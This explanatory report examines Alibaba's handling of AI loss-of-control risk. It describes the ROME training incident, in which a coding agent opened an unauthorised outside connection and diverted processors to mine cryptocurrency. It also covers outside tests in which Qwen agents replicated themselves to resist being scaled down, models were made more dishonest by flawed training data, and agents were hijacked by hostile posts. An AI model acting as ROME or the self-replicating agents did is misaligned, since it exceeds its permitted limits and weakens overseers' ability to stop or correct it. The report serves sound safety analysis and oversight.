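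The World Internet Conference report has a looser connection to Alibaba. It lists Wang Xingguang and Zhang Rong of Alibaba Cloud among several dozen experts and contributors, some of whom supplied text or comments. The list also includes people from Tencent, MiniMax and other companies. Neither Wang nor Zhang was in the writing group, most of whose members came from Beijing research institutes. The report shows that Alibaba Cloud staff took part in a discussion of AI safety, but it is weak evidence of the company's own views.

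Zeng and colleagues open with the pressing risks, including models that are hard to interpret, weak resistance to attack, dependence on fragile supply chains, and deepfakes. They count about 400 recorded AI incidents in 2019 and more than 7,900 in 2024. Their opening survey doesn't name loss of control, and a later section covers preventing major global risks.

### Naming the risk and reducing it

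A policy paper can reduce a risk by leading someone to fund research, set a rule or stop a release. Gu and colleagues recommend joint research into the sources of AI risk, but they announce no project, budget or commitment from Alibaba. AAIG could do some of that research, since explainability was one of its founding topics, but none of its four papers studies why a model behaves in ways its developers did not intend.

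*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a review from November, describes companies as moving from principles and voluntary commitments towards specific requirements for how they develop, evaluate and release models. The Alibaba draft contains one such requirement, in a footnote on the Chinese standards companies use to register a model with the government. Gu and colleagues report that the standards require a test of at least 4,000 questions, of which the model must pass at least 95%. These questions can measure what a model says, but the draft has no comparable figure for whether people can stop a model that is doing something they didn't ask for.

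## The ROME agent that acted outside its training task

In December 2025, researchers linked to Alibaba disclosed that ROME, a coding agent they were training, had connected to a computer outside their network and used their processors to mine cryptocurrency, without being asked to do either. They described the incident in one subsection of *Let It Flow* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a long paper about how to train agents efficiently. The press reported it in March 2026.

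### The team and its agent

The paper's byline is "ROCK & ROLL & IFLOW & DT Joint Team", and it lists nearly ninety authors without their employers. But the training ran on Alibaba Cloud servers behind Alibaba Cloud's firewall, and the team released a new benchmark through Alibaba's account on the code-sharing site GitHub. Cointelegraph's *AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining during training, researchers say* links the four teams to Alibaba's AI ecosystem. The paper does not place them in the Qwen team or in AAIG.

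ROME has 30 billion parameters, uses about 3 billion of them for each token, and builds on a Qwen3 model. It mainly writes and repairs software but can also do tasks such as planning a trip. The team trained it on more than a million trajectories, which are records of an agent's commands, file changes and results as it worked through a task.

ROME was good for its size but far from the strongest agent of its time. It solved 24.7% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, against 13.5% for Qwen's coding model of the same size. It still opened an outside connection and started mining, so this kind of behavior doesn't require an exceptionally capable model.

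### How ROME learned from live tools

ROME first trained on about 800 billion tokens of code, reasoning and task records, some of them from stronger models such as Anthropic's Claude. It then imitated selected examples. Reinforcement learning came last, on about 2,000 tasks chosen from 60,000 candidates, and each round worked like this:

1. A system called ROCK starts a sandbox containing the files and software for one task.
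2. ROME issues a command, the sandbox runs it and returns the result, and ROME chooses its next command. This can go on for many turns.
3. When ROME finishes, unit tests, small programs that check whether code works, determine the reward. ROME earns a positive reward only if its work passes all of them.
4. A system called ROLL uses the rewards to adjust the model's parameters, and the updated model starts new tasks.

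The commands really run, so a mistake can damage files or reach a network. ROCK can manage tens of thousands of sandboxes at once, too many for people to monitor in real time.

The team also had to decide how much credit each step in a successful run deserved. It divided runs into chunks, most of which end with the use of a tool, and gave each chunk this credit:

credit = γ^d × final reward

Here d is the number of chunks between that step and the end of the run, and γ is a number no greater than 1. If γ were 0.9, a chunk five chunks from the end would get 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of the reward. The formula weights each step only by its position in the run, so if ROME opened an unnecessary outside connection and then passed the tests, the training would credit the connection along with the useful work.

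This can explain why the training didn't discourage side activities, but not why they began. Mining cryptocurrency doesn't help a program pass its tests, so the incident doesn't look like ordinary reward hacking.

### What the firewall caught

The first sign of trouble came from Alibaba Cloud's firewall rather than the training results. Early one morning, it reported a burst of violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach machines on the internal network and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team assumed it had an ordinary security problem, such as a badly configured limit on outgoing traffic or an intruder.

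But the violations came back at irregular times across several training runs. The researchers compared the alert times with their training records and found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed the model starting the steps that led to the traffic.

In the case the researchers found most striking, the agent opened and used a connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. Such a connection can let an outsider into the machine, bypassing filters that check only incoming traffic. The agent also diverted graphics processors from training to cryptocurrency mining. No task prompt asked for either action, and the tasks didn't require them.

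### The team's response

The researchers gathered the logs from the whole dataset and sorted the problems into three groups. "Safety and security" covers harmful actions, whether the agent starts them itself or an attacker induces them. "Controllability" means staying within the limits and rules people have set, including not doing anything irreversible without permission. This is close to the concern about loss of control. "Trustworthiness" means that people can follow and audit what the agent did, and that it doesn't deceive them.

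They then built training data around these groups by collecting, buying and generating risky scenarios, and by writing a system that hides hazards in ordinary tasks. In a code-editing task, for example, the quickest way to finish might be to change protected system files. Other hazards come from hostile instructions, malicious files in a code repository, or tools with harmful side effects. For each task, the team produced a "golden" trajectory, in which the agent avoids the hazard, to use in later training.

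Most of those hazards involve someone setting a trap, but the team's account of the incident includes no attacker. The protected-files example is a better match because the agent goes wrong while pursuing its own task. It is also unclear whether the training worked, because the paper's evaluations measure coding, tool use and general problem-solving, but not the rate of violations before and after training. The team already had the logs and hazard generator it needed to measure that rate.

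Particle.news' *Alibaba-Affiliated AI Agent Attempted Crypto Mining and Opened Reverse SSH Tunnel* reports that the team also tightened the sandbox after the discovery, but the paper mentions no such change. The paper describes ROCK as already limiting each sandbox's network access, and doesn't explain how the agent's traffic got out anyway.

Stricter limits might not have disrupted training much. The team had already dropped reinforcement learning tasks that depended on unreliable outside services, so many of the remaining tasks could presumably have run with outside connections blocked.

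### Was this loss of control?

ROME closely resembles the hypothetical software-repair agent described earlier, which ran programs that no engineer had requested. In that example, the company would lose control only if its engineers could no longer stop the agent.

The team arguably did lose control for a while. The agent repeatedly crossed limits that people had set for it while the team was looking for an intruder or a bad setting, and they couldn't correct it because they didn't know it was responsible. The researchers acknowledge that an open connection to an outside machine also weakens supervision. The discovery depended on a firewall outside the training system, which a smaller laboratory might not have had.

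But nothing in the account suggests that the agent resisted correction, copied itself elsewhere or kept running after somebody tried to stop it. The paper doesn't describe how the episodes ended, but the team could presumably have shut the servers down at any point. The team found the cause, finished and released the model, and used it in its own coding product.

Whether the incident was a loss of control depends on which of the definitions discussed earlier is used. It would count under Li Qiang's glossary entry, because the system departed from the objectives people intended. It would not count under the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because there was always a clear way to regain control. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues' idea that control exists at several levels fits best, since the team lost control of what happened in some sandboxes but kept control of the project.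 By the definition used here, the incident was a serious containment failure but not a loss of control.

### Thin evidence

Even that judgement rests on a few paragraphs by the people who ran the training. They published no log extracts, dates or episode counts, and did not say which version of the model was involved. They mentioned a statistical analysis of the problems but gave none of its figures. Outsiders can't tell how long the mining lasted, whether it earned anything, or whether the connection carried any data.

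The researchers refer to the "intended" sandbox and the "assumed" execution boundary, which leaves open whether the agent got around a working barrier or used an opening the team didn't know about. Both are dangerous, but getting around a working barrier would show much more about the agent's abilities.

ROME may also have started the mining by accident, by installing a package that contained a hidden mining program. Coding agents often download and run software written by strangers, and some of it contains such programs. The mining traffic would then coincide with ROME's tool use, and the logs would record the agent starting the step that led to it. The outside connection is harder to explain this way, because the researchers say the agent itself established and used it.

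Publishing the full log of one mining episode could probably settle the matter. It would show whether the agent wrote the mining command or ran somebody else's program, and what reasoning came before it. The account due to receive the coins would be another clue, since security researchers might recognise it from earlier attacks.

### How the press told it

Most of the coverage got the main facts right. The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026) included the team's first, mistaken diagnosis, and Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* reported that the tasks had neither prompted nor required the agent's actions. The exaggeration was mostly in the headlines. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) suggests an escape, but the paper doesn't show the agent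 moving itself to another machine. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining* implies cunning. The researchers wrote that the mining "quietly" took computing power from training, but gave no evidence that the agent tried to hide it from them.

The heise online article *AI agent secretly mines cryptocurrency during training* wrongly reports that the team ruled out prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads, and any other manipulation. The researchers said only that the task prompts didn't ask for mining or outside connections, so hostile text in a downloaded file could still explain the behavior.

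Oramas (2026), in *Alibaba-Linked AI Agent ROME Attempts Crypto Mining and Network Tunnelling During Training*, gives the agent a motive, writing that ROME apparently determined that more computing power and money would help it complete its tasks. Some safety researchers expect capable agents to seek resources, because resources help with almost any goal. But ROME was using up computing power rather than gaining it, and the paper describes no way for it to spend coins on passing unit tests. The paper calls the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of using tools under reinforcement learning, a phrase that is ambiguous but doesn't describe a plan.

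### What Alibaba now offers for containing agents

Alibaba has since made broad promises about keeping agents within limits, mostly in product announcements. In March 2026 it released OpenSandbox, free software that gives agents an isolated place to run code and browse the web, according to gentic.news' *Alibaba's OpenSandbox Aims to Standardize AI Agent Execution* (2026). In May, Alibaba said safety features in Bailian, its platform for running models, ensure that autonomous agents "always remain within defined boundaries". The announcement doesn't explain how the features work, and "always" is a strong claim because ROME's developers also had a sandbox with network limits.

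In July, Alibaba Group's *Alibaba Cloud Unveils Agent-Native Innovations at WAIC 2026* (2026) announced tools to govern and coordinate groups of agents. Enterprise DNA reported that one of them, AgentLoop, traces and evaluates agents as they run.

AgentCore, which Alibaba Cloud launched at the Apsara Conference in September, combines many of these functions for companies that run large numbers of agents. 阿里云, Alibaba Cloud under its Chinese name, describes four that matter here:

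- **Isolation.** Agents run code and use browsers in sandboxes, with each session separate from the others.
- **Permissions.** A company can give each agent an identity and limit what it may do. A gateway controls its use of outside tools and services.
- **Records.** The platform logs the course of each task and each use of a tool, so engineers can find the step that went wrong.
- **Evaluation.** A second agent grades the work, and people review some of the results.

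ROME's developers had to match firewall alerts to training records themselves, and a good record of tool use would have shortened the search. But if ROME launched an innocent-looking program that then began to mine cryptocurrency, the record might show only the launch. A company would still need something like the firewall that caught ROME.

Alibaba's figures for AgentCore concern reliability. The company claims that agents complete more than 99% of tasks, that the platform cuts the response time for faults in live use to a second or less, and that the grading agent is more than 90% accurate when compared with human experts. None of these figures measures how often an agent exceeds its permissions, so a run that repaired the software but also mined cryptocurrency could count as a completed task.

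The December upgrade has the same emphasis. AgentCore can now follow a task across several agents and sessions, according to IT之家's *阿里云升级 AgentCore 并推出多款新工具，每单交付耗时降低约 75%*. This could help with supervision, because the trail would otherwise break when one agent hands work to another. But the stated purpose is to find failures and delays and measure cost. The platform also supports agents that run around the clock, according to 界面's *阿里云升级AgentCore，推动AI Coding从编程提速走向交付提效* (2026), so there are more hours when nobody is watching them.

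Alibaba Cloud also advertises a study by the research firm Omdia that compares cloud companies' offerings across Asia and Oceania and ranks Alibaba Cloud highest in areas including agent security. In its summary of the study, Alibaba mentions no test of whether an agent could escape its environment.

The best statement of the principle is in remarks on Qoder, Alibaba's coding tool, that Fudan University published. According to them, safety has to come from the design of the system rather than a model's own discretion, through isolated sandboxes, the fewest permissions an agent needs, and separate approval for risky operations. Training data like the ROME team's is a useful extra safeguard, but by this standard it can't be the main one.

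### Would these safeguards hold?

The four questions give a better result here than they did for Qwen3Guard:

| Safeguard | Covers hazards from the system itself? | Looks at actions? | Holds if the model doesn't cooperate? | Does a bad result stop anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME's safety training | Yes, as well as attacks | Yes | No | The paper mentions no effect on release |
| Sandboxes and permissions | Yes | Yes | Yes, if there are no gaps | They block the action |
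| Firewall alerts and activity records | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the agent can't alter them | Only if people respond |
| AgentCore's grading agent | Partly, as it mainly grades task results | Yes, through the records | Partly | It can hold back a new version of an agent |

Sandboxes are the strongest of these, but a single wrong setting can make one ineffective, and engineers may not find the error until an agent does, so monitoring matters even when a sandbox looks secure. The grading agent is weaker because it is also a model. It could miss something that looks like normal work, or a hostile file could mislead both it and the agent it is checking.

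After the ROME alerts, the developers investigated and created new training data, but the paper doesn't mention a pause in training or a rule that would have required one. AgentCore lets a company test a changed agent and release it gradually, which could stop a bad version, but the customer decides what standard the new version must meet.

AgentCore also protects customers running finished agents, whereas ROME misbehaved during training. DeepSeek, another Chinese AI company, has written more bluntly about its training systems. In September 2026 it published a paper on a platform that runs more than 380,000 sandboxes simultaneously at its peak, according to 联合早报's *DeepSeek披露智能体训练平台 提升效率并降低失控风险*. DeepSeek said that, in its experience, agents can't be trusted while they work. They may damage their environment or look for answers through unintended channels, and no single mechanism can prevent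 all misbehaviour. Alibaba could publish a similar account of the sandboxes, network limits and alarms around its own training, including its month-long self-improvement run.

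## Safety tests of Qwen models, by Alibaba and by outsiders

The public knows what ROME did because its developers chose to describe it. Evidence about the safety of the Qwen models that Alibaba sells or gives away comes from what the company publishes at each release and from later tests by outsiders. Alibaba's launch material covers coding, mathematics and agents in detail but has little on loss of control. Outsiders have tested for deception and self-copying, but mostly in Qwen models that are now more than a year old.

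### What Alibaba published with Qwen3

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) groups the Qwen team's benchmarks for the finished Qwen3 models into five categories: general knowledge, alignment, mathematics and logic, agents and coding, and multilingual tasks. None of the listed benchmarks tests how the models handle dangerous requests, or tests for deception, self-replication, sabotage or resistance to shutdown.

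"Alignment" here means that a model does what users ask and writes answers they like. Of the group's five benchmarks, one checks whether a model follows precise instructions, two measure how well its general answers match human preferences, and two test its writing. Qwen3-235B, the largest model, scored 95.6 on Arena-Hard, one of the preference tests, and OpenAI's o1 scored 92.1. A model could score that high and still mislead users whenever they preferred a false answer.

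The final stage of reinforcement learning had similar aims. It rewarded more than 20 kinds of task, which the team grouped under five abilities: following instructions, keeping to a format, matching preferences, using tools, and handling special situations such as answering from supplied documents. The list does not include honesty, though the last group did include reducing invented facts. Some rewards came from exact rules, which the team said help to prevent reward hacking. Others came from a model trained on human preferences, which estimated what people would like without a correct answer to compare against.

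The team labelled more than 30 trillion tokens of training data for qualities including educational value, subject and safety, so that it could filter and mix the data better. This may have removed some harmful text, but it doesn't show how the finished model behaves.

To register a model in China, Alibaba also has to pass the 4,000-question test mentioned earlier, but that test covers what a model says, not what it does as an agent.

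### From Qwen3.5 to Qwen4-Max

Qwen's GitHub repository has summaries of the open models that followed. The one for Qwen3.5, from February 2026, highlights reinforcement learning across "million-agent environments" and support for 201 languages. The Qwen3.6 summary is about coding, and the Qwen3.8 summary is about finishing long tasks more reliably. None of them mentions a safety test. Alibaba may still have run such tests, since the summaries are short and link to blog posts and model cards (the data sheets that developers publish with a model).

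Alibaba (2026) announced Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August with its rankings on public leaderboards and an account of the 16-day programming run, in which the model wrote an agent framework (software for running agents). Alibaba called the framework "self-evolving" because the model improved it using feedback from users, other programmers' methods and its own test results. The announcement presents work "without human intervention" as a strength, but mentions no safety tests or limits on what the model could do during the run.

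Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max without a technical report or model card and had not disclosed its training data or methods, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. The repository now links to a model card, but Alibaba spent weeks promoting the model's ability to work alone before outsiders had any document that might have described its safety testing.

Qwen4-Max is the clearest exception, because Alibaba reported the result of its internal evaluations of dangerous tasks. Those evaluations were a real release test, but for misuse. The company's only disclosed check for a model departing from its developers' wishes is still the May experiment in which Qwen3.7-Max monitored training runs for reward hacking, which was a training tool, not a release test.

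Alibaba was one of four companies out of nine that did not answer a safety survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic AI risk, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

How much outsiders can find out for themselves depends on whether Alibaba releases a model's weights:

| Model | Released | Weights |
|---|---|---|
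| Qwen3-235B | By May 2025 | Open |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | Closed |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | Open |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | Closed |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | Open |
| Qwen4-Max | November 2026 | Closed |

### Teaching a Qwen model to lie

The most detailed outside tests come from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 recent models, including Qwen3-235B and the closed Qwen3-Max, though not every experiment included all 13.

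They tested honesty with a benchmark called MASK, which tries to separate lies from mistakes by comparing a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure. Suppose a model says, when asked plainly, that a medicine can damage the liver. A second prompt makes it a salesman for the manufacturer, and a customer asks about side effects. If the model now denies the danger, MASK counts the answer as dishonest, whereas a model that never knew about the danger would only be wrong.

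The researchers wanted to know whether bad training data could make a model more dishonest in general. They further trained four open models, including Qwen3-235B, on clean instructions and answers mixed with wrong medical answers. Dishonesty fell when they cut the share of wrong answers from 50% to 1%, but at 1% it was still about 30% for Qwen3-235B and 24% for a model from ByteDance, another Chinese company.

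The chart behind these figures plots the change from the original model, so the 30% most likely means 30 more dishonest answers in every hundred. The discussion gives no figure for the control, a model trained only on the clean data. Extra training can weaken earlier training even when the data is good, so the medical errors may not have caused all of the rise.

In a related experiment, small, plausible errors often did as much damage as glaring ones. Anyone who adapts an open model could therefore make it less honest by accident, as a hospital might if it trained Qwen on its own records and a few of them were wrong.

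Liu and colleagues' result is also awkward for Alibaba, because Qwen3.8-Max built and checked its own training data in the month-long self-improvement run. A model that makes subtle mistakes could put them into its successor's data and then miss them when checking. Liu and colleagues did not test a run like this, but their result is a good reason to measure an updated model's honesty as well as its coding. Alibaba reported only a capability score.

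The laboratory also trained the four models on conversations liked by simulated users. The models became more dishonest when some of those users were biased than when the users were normal. Qwen3's training also used human preferences, but the experiment used different training methods and simulated users, so it doesn't show that Alibaba's training had this effect. Alibaba could measure the effect before a release.

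### Can Qwen copy itself?

Safety researchers worry about self-replication because an AI agent that can copy itself to other machines is much harder to shut down. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai published *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They said the systems they tested could copy themselves without human help, use copying to avoid shutdown and create a chain of copies. OpenAI and Google had reported the lowest level of self-replication risk for their flagship models. The Fudan researchers warned that people could eventually lose control of a growing population of AIs.

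The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, later tested the separate skills a model would need to replicate itself. In the third quarter of 2025, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, five of the strongest models did best at the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto new computers and keep their access. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Fudan result, because starting a second copy where the files and permissions are already in place is far easier than getting onto somebody else's machine and staying there.

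Shanghai AI Laboratory's test is the most useful one for Qwen because it includes six Qwen models. The agent runs as a service on a cluster, a group of computers whose software starts and stops programs automatically. The agent is instructed to keep the service available and told that the cluster may cut services back to save resources. An automatic process then keeps reducing the number of copies of the service. If the agent adds copies to its existing deployment, the group of copies that the cluster manages as a unit, the process cuts those too. To succeed, the agent has to create a new deployment that the process doesn't affect.

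The table gives the share of runs in which each model took each step, with three models from other developers for comparison:

| Model | Started at least one more copy | Moved to a new deployment | Went beyond three copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| QwQ-32B | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B, with or without reasoning | 60% | 0% | 0% |
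| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 100% | 0% | 40% |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 100% | 10% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 40% | 90% |

Every figure is a multiple of ten, which suggests ten runs per model. With so few runs, a result of 60% is consistent with a true rate between about 30% and 85%, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The jump from Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-32B is too large for that.

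Qwen almost never completed the escape. In an example from Liu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B requested nine copies in its shrinking deployment, saw the number fall, and requested nine again. That looks more like a lack of skill than restraint, and a later model may well have the skill. The example also fits badly with the 0% in the last column, so the count of excess copies may leave out copies within the original deployment.

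The copies were also limited. Liu and colleagues define self-replication as copying a model's weights, code and working environment onto other machines. But the laboratory doesn't have the Claude models' weights, so those agents can only have copied the program that calls the model. The same was probably true of Qwen, because the set-up was the same. The test therefore measures whether an agent will add copies of its own service when the cluster removes them, which is an early part of the self-replication problem.

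An earlier experiment, in the first edition of the laboratory's report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), is more troubling. The researchers varied the conditions, for instance by limiting the resources the agent could use. Qwen3-32B without reasoning kept copying itself at high rates in every setting, and the limits reduced this only slightly. The model may have ignored the limits or been too weak to take them into account, and either would be a problem for an engineer responsible for the cluster.

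These results stop at Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized model from 2025, and don't include Qwen3-Max. Qwen3.8-Max can work for 16 days and write its own agent framework, so its results could be very different.

### An agent that rewrites its own instructions

In another experiment, the laboratory studied agents that learn while in use, which resembles, on a small scale, what Eddie Wu expects of superintelligence. Agents on the OpenClaw platform can rewrite the file that describes their character and rules. The researchers let agents read Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and change their files in response. They then checked how often hostile posts could take over an agent, and whether a file rewritten by one agent helped other agents.

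With the rewritten file, the attack success rate fell from 53% to 33% for Qwen3-32B and from 37% to 33% for Qwen3-235B. The percentages match multiples of one-thirtieth, so each model probably faced 30 attacks, and the improvement for Qwen3-235B would be a single attack. The rate for MiniMax-M2.1, from another Chinese developer, fell from 3% to zero.

The agents did not become less safe, which is mildly good news, but they had been reading safety advice. Liu and colleagues found that 34 of the 100 most popular posts on Moltbook discussed safety, and they attributed this to human interference in the forum. An agent that learned from a forum full of shortcuts and tricks might rewrite its rules to be less safe. In a separate experiment, the laboratory found that most agents picked up shortcuts and reward hacking from records of their own past work, and that reminding them to be safe helped only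 a little.

### Concordia AI's monitoring

Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety in China, tracks models from 15 developers over time. Its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. The highest risk index for loss of control had risen by 50% over the previous year, more than in any other area, according to the summary, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. Qwen's indices rose and then fell in the other three areas. The summary gives no separate figure for Qwen on loss of control.

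Concordia used honesty tests as an early warning of loss of control, because a dishonest model may misreport what it can do or what it has done. On MASK, the honesty test it used, only four models scored above 80 out of 100, and 30% scored below 50. Honesty is a sensible but partial proxy. The agent that troubled ROME's developers opened a connection and used processors, and an agent could do both while answering every question truthfully.

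Concordia AI's first-quarter report, published in May 2026, was headlined that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated, according to the list of posts in its *AI Safety in China*. The headline describes the industry, but it fits Alibaba's published work well. An August update reported that risk indices had risen severalfold, though some of that rise may come from changes in the tests, because Concordia had launched a new version of its platform in July.

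### What a test can and cannot show

AISI cautions that a perfect score on its replication benchmark would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate in practice, or that it would try to without prompting. Ability still matters, because a model that can't do something is safe in that respect whatever its training has inclined it to do. A failed test of ability is therefore reassuring until the next model comes out, and when a model passes, developers know to check whether it is inclined to use that ability.

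Most of these tests also prompt the behaviour they measure. The Shanghai agents had instructions to keep their service running, and copying was the obvious way to do it. The laboratory's 2025 experiment on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) directly asked models to hit a particular score below their best. Models that were better at following instructions were also more easily led to underperform. This shows that they can hide their abilities on request, but not whether any would do so unasked.

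Prompted behaviour still matters, because customers give agents instructions like "keep the service available" every day, and few of them think to add an exception for shutdowns. An agent with an ordinary goal like this could treat a shutdown as an obstacle even if it had no wish to survive. The test imitates this situation, though it makes the conflict much more obvious than it would be in real work.

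ROME's cryptocurrency mining was spontaneous, unlike the behaviour seen in the laboratory, but its developers did not publish how often it happened or a controlled comparison. Alibaba already has the sandboxes and tasks for a better test. It would give Qwen3.8-Max thousands of ordinary software tasks in a sealed environment, with access to processors, credentials and network connections that the tasks don't need, and count how often the model used them.

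A model may also notice that it is being tested. The Fudan researchers listed situational awareness, a model's grasp of its own circumstances, among the abilities that made replication possible, and the same ability would help a model recognise a test. The result could then understate or overstate the risk. A model might behave well because it recognises the test, or copy itself because the scenario looks like a puzzle with an intended solution. Researchers can make tests more realistic and check a model's reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model may not write down everything that influences it.

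### What open weights change

Alibaba can put a guard model in front of the Qwen chatbot on its own servers. People who download Qwen3.8-Max get only the weights, and they decide whether to install Qwen3Guard, keep records or limit network access. Alibaba doesn't see their conversations, so it would learn of a runaway agent only if the operator noticed and reported it.

A downloaded model includes its safety training, but the new owner can change it. Liu and colleagues measured honesty rather than refusals, and a small share of bad data was enough to damage it in a 235-billion-parameter model. People who want to remove safety training have an easier task than the researchers, because they can choose data for that purpose. A developer therefore has to judge an open model partly by what it could do after someone changes it.

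Alibaba offered Qwen3.8-Max through its own servers on 3 August 2026 and released the weights on 12 August, which left outsiders nine days to test the model before the release became permanent. If someone found a serious fault later, Alibaba could publish a corrected version but could not recall the copies people had already saved. Developers can lower this risk by releasing a model in stages, and Concordia reported a staged release for GLM-5.3, another Chinese model, in September.

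Open weights also make self-replication easier. An agent built on a closed model would have to steal closely guarded weights to make a full copy of itself, while one built on Qwen3.8-27B could download its weights from a public website. Size gives the largest model, Qwen3.8-Max, some protection. At one byte per parameter, it takes up about 2.4 terabytes and needs a rack of expensive processors. The 27-billion-parameter version takes up 27 gigabytes, which a powerful desktop computer can handle.

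Whoever runs a copy of an open model can switch it off. But releasing a model moves control from one company with a security department to thousands of operators, and the least secure of them may not have a firewall like the one that caught ROME. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel argue in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that governments from Brussels to Beijing are promoting open models while leaving the risks largely unaddressed. They estimate that the best open models trail closed ones by about 15% in performance, and think the open models may keep catching up.

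### The case for open models

The research described above is the strongest evidence for the other side. Liu and colleagues could retrain Qwen3-235B on bad data because they had its weights, and all four models in that experiment were open. With Qwen3-Max they could only send prompts and read the answers. Open weights give researchers access that the developer can't refuse, and let them keep one fixed version, repeat each other's experiments, and study the numbers inside the model for signs that it recognises a test or is hiding something.

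Open weights also let customers find problems. Cohere was running Qwen3.8-Flash-Next in its own sandbox, which is how it saw the model try to upload a file to a server in Beijing. Concordia's first report also found that open models were generally about as safe as closed ones, except on biological risks, where they scored notably lower. But Concordia tested the models as released, and the main objection to open weights concerns what people do to the models afterwards.

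The argument for openness is better for loss of control than for misuse. A criminal who wants help with a weapon gains a lot from a model without safeguards, and research does little to stop him. Almost every operator wants to avoid a runaway agent, so they have reason to use what researchers find. But outside research helps only if it comes early enough and somebody acts on it. The published Shanghai results for Qwen came after the models' release, and outsiders can't delay a release or see what a model did during training, which is when ROME went wrong.

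Alibaba could get much of the benefit at less risk by giving selected researchers the weights some months before the public and letting them publish freely. Qwen4-Max would be the obvious model to start with, because it is the company's most capable and its weights are closed, so researchers need Alibaba's permission to retrain it or study its internals.

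## Alibaba's policies and commitments compared with other developers' frameworks

Outsiders can find faults in a Qwen model, but only Alibaba can hold back a release or halt a training run. Its own rules, the pledges it has signed and Chinese law could each require it to do so, but in practice they mostly require it to control its models' output and how customers use them. Alibaba lists controllability among its principles, but it has published no rule requiring a specific safeguard or a halt if a model shows a dangerous ability.

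### Whose conduct the rules govern

Alibaba's main public statement is *Model Governance*, a page on its website. It lists six principles for AI development: people-centricity, inclusion and integrity, privacy protection, safety and reliability, trustworthiness and controllability, and open co-governance. The page does not define them, and its detailed rules are for people who use Qwen.

Users may not use Qwen to harm minors, invade privacy, promote violence or terrorism, commit fraud, spread disinformation or exploit workers. They also may not use it to infer people's emotions at work or in education unless the law permits it, a restriction that closely follows the European Union's AI Act. The specific bans don't mention chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, although the general ban on causing harm would cover them.

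Alibaba also treats healthcare, critical infrastructure and law enforcement as high-risk. For serious medical, legal or financial decisions, a qualified professional must review the model's output before anyone finalises it or passes it on. This is Alibaba's only published rule that bears on passive loss of control. Alibaba assigns this duty to the customer and writes that responsibility always rests with whoever deploys the model.

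Alibaba enforces the rules through automated checks, human review and user reports. The page gives "the Qwen model" the power to investigate, issue warnings and take legal action, presumably a slip for Alibaba's staff. The penalties include removing content and closing accounts, so Alibaba can't apply them to someone who downloaded the weights and never had an account.

Rules for Alibaba's own staff appear in Alibaba's *2026 阿里巴巴環境、社會和治理報告* (2026), its annual report on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters:

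| Rule | Who has to follow it | Published consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | Users | Warnings, removed content, closed accounts, legal action |
| High-risk situations | Organisations that deploy Qwen | The same |
| Ethics review | Alibaba's project teams | None |
| Security rules for AI technology | Alibaba's business units | Inspection, then improvements |
| Behaviour guide | Models and applications | None |

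The behaviour guide is the only one of these rules that addresses the system itself. Alibaba says the guide, which it has released publicly, sets limits on how models behave and gives a way to resolve conflicting instructions. Such a guide can shape training, but it can't restrain a model that departs from it.

The security rules for AI technology are newer, since Alibaba did not list them among its group-wide rules a year earlier. In the year to March 2026, the company used them to inspect its main businesses for AI risks in "office and production environments". Alibaba does not say whether those environments include training clusters, where the ROME incident happened.

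### What Alibaba means by controllability

Qian Lei, a vice-president of Alibaba, came closest to explaining the term at a seminar in December 2024. Liu (2024), in *Alibaba has proposed a governance path for AI*, reports that Qian listed the measures Alibaba used to make large models more controllable and reduce the risks of applying them. Staff screen and label the training data, add safety examples during training, and assess each model before release to ensure that enough of its output passes for each type of risk. After release, they use external guardrails and daily inspections to check whether the results meet expectations.

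All these measures act on data or output. Under them, a model counts as controllable if its answers stay within limits, so it could pass every content check and still open a connection that no engineer requested.

The English name of the principle has also changed. Alibaba's 2022 announcement called it "trustable and accountable", which was probably a loose translation, since the current Chinese name, 可信可控, means "trustworthy and controllable".

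Alibaba goes a little further in its 2026 ESG report than Qian did. It writes that agents bring new safety and ethical challenges, and it counts its free sandbox software, OpenSandbox, among its governance tools. The software can control an agent's network access and limit the computing resources it uses. OpenSandbox has a silver badge for good practice from the Open Source Security Foundation, but the badge is based on how well a project manages its security and gives little indication of whether an agent could escape.

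### The ethics committee

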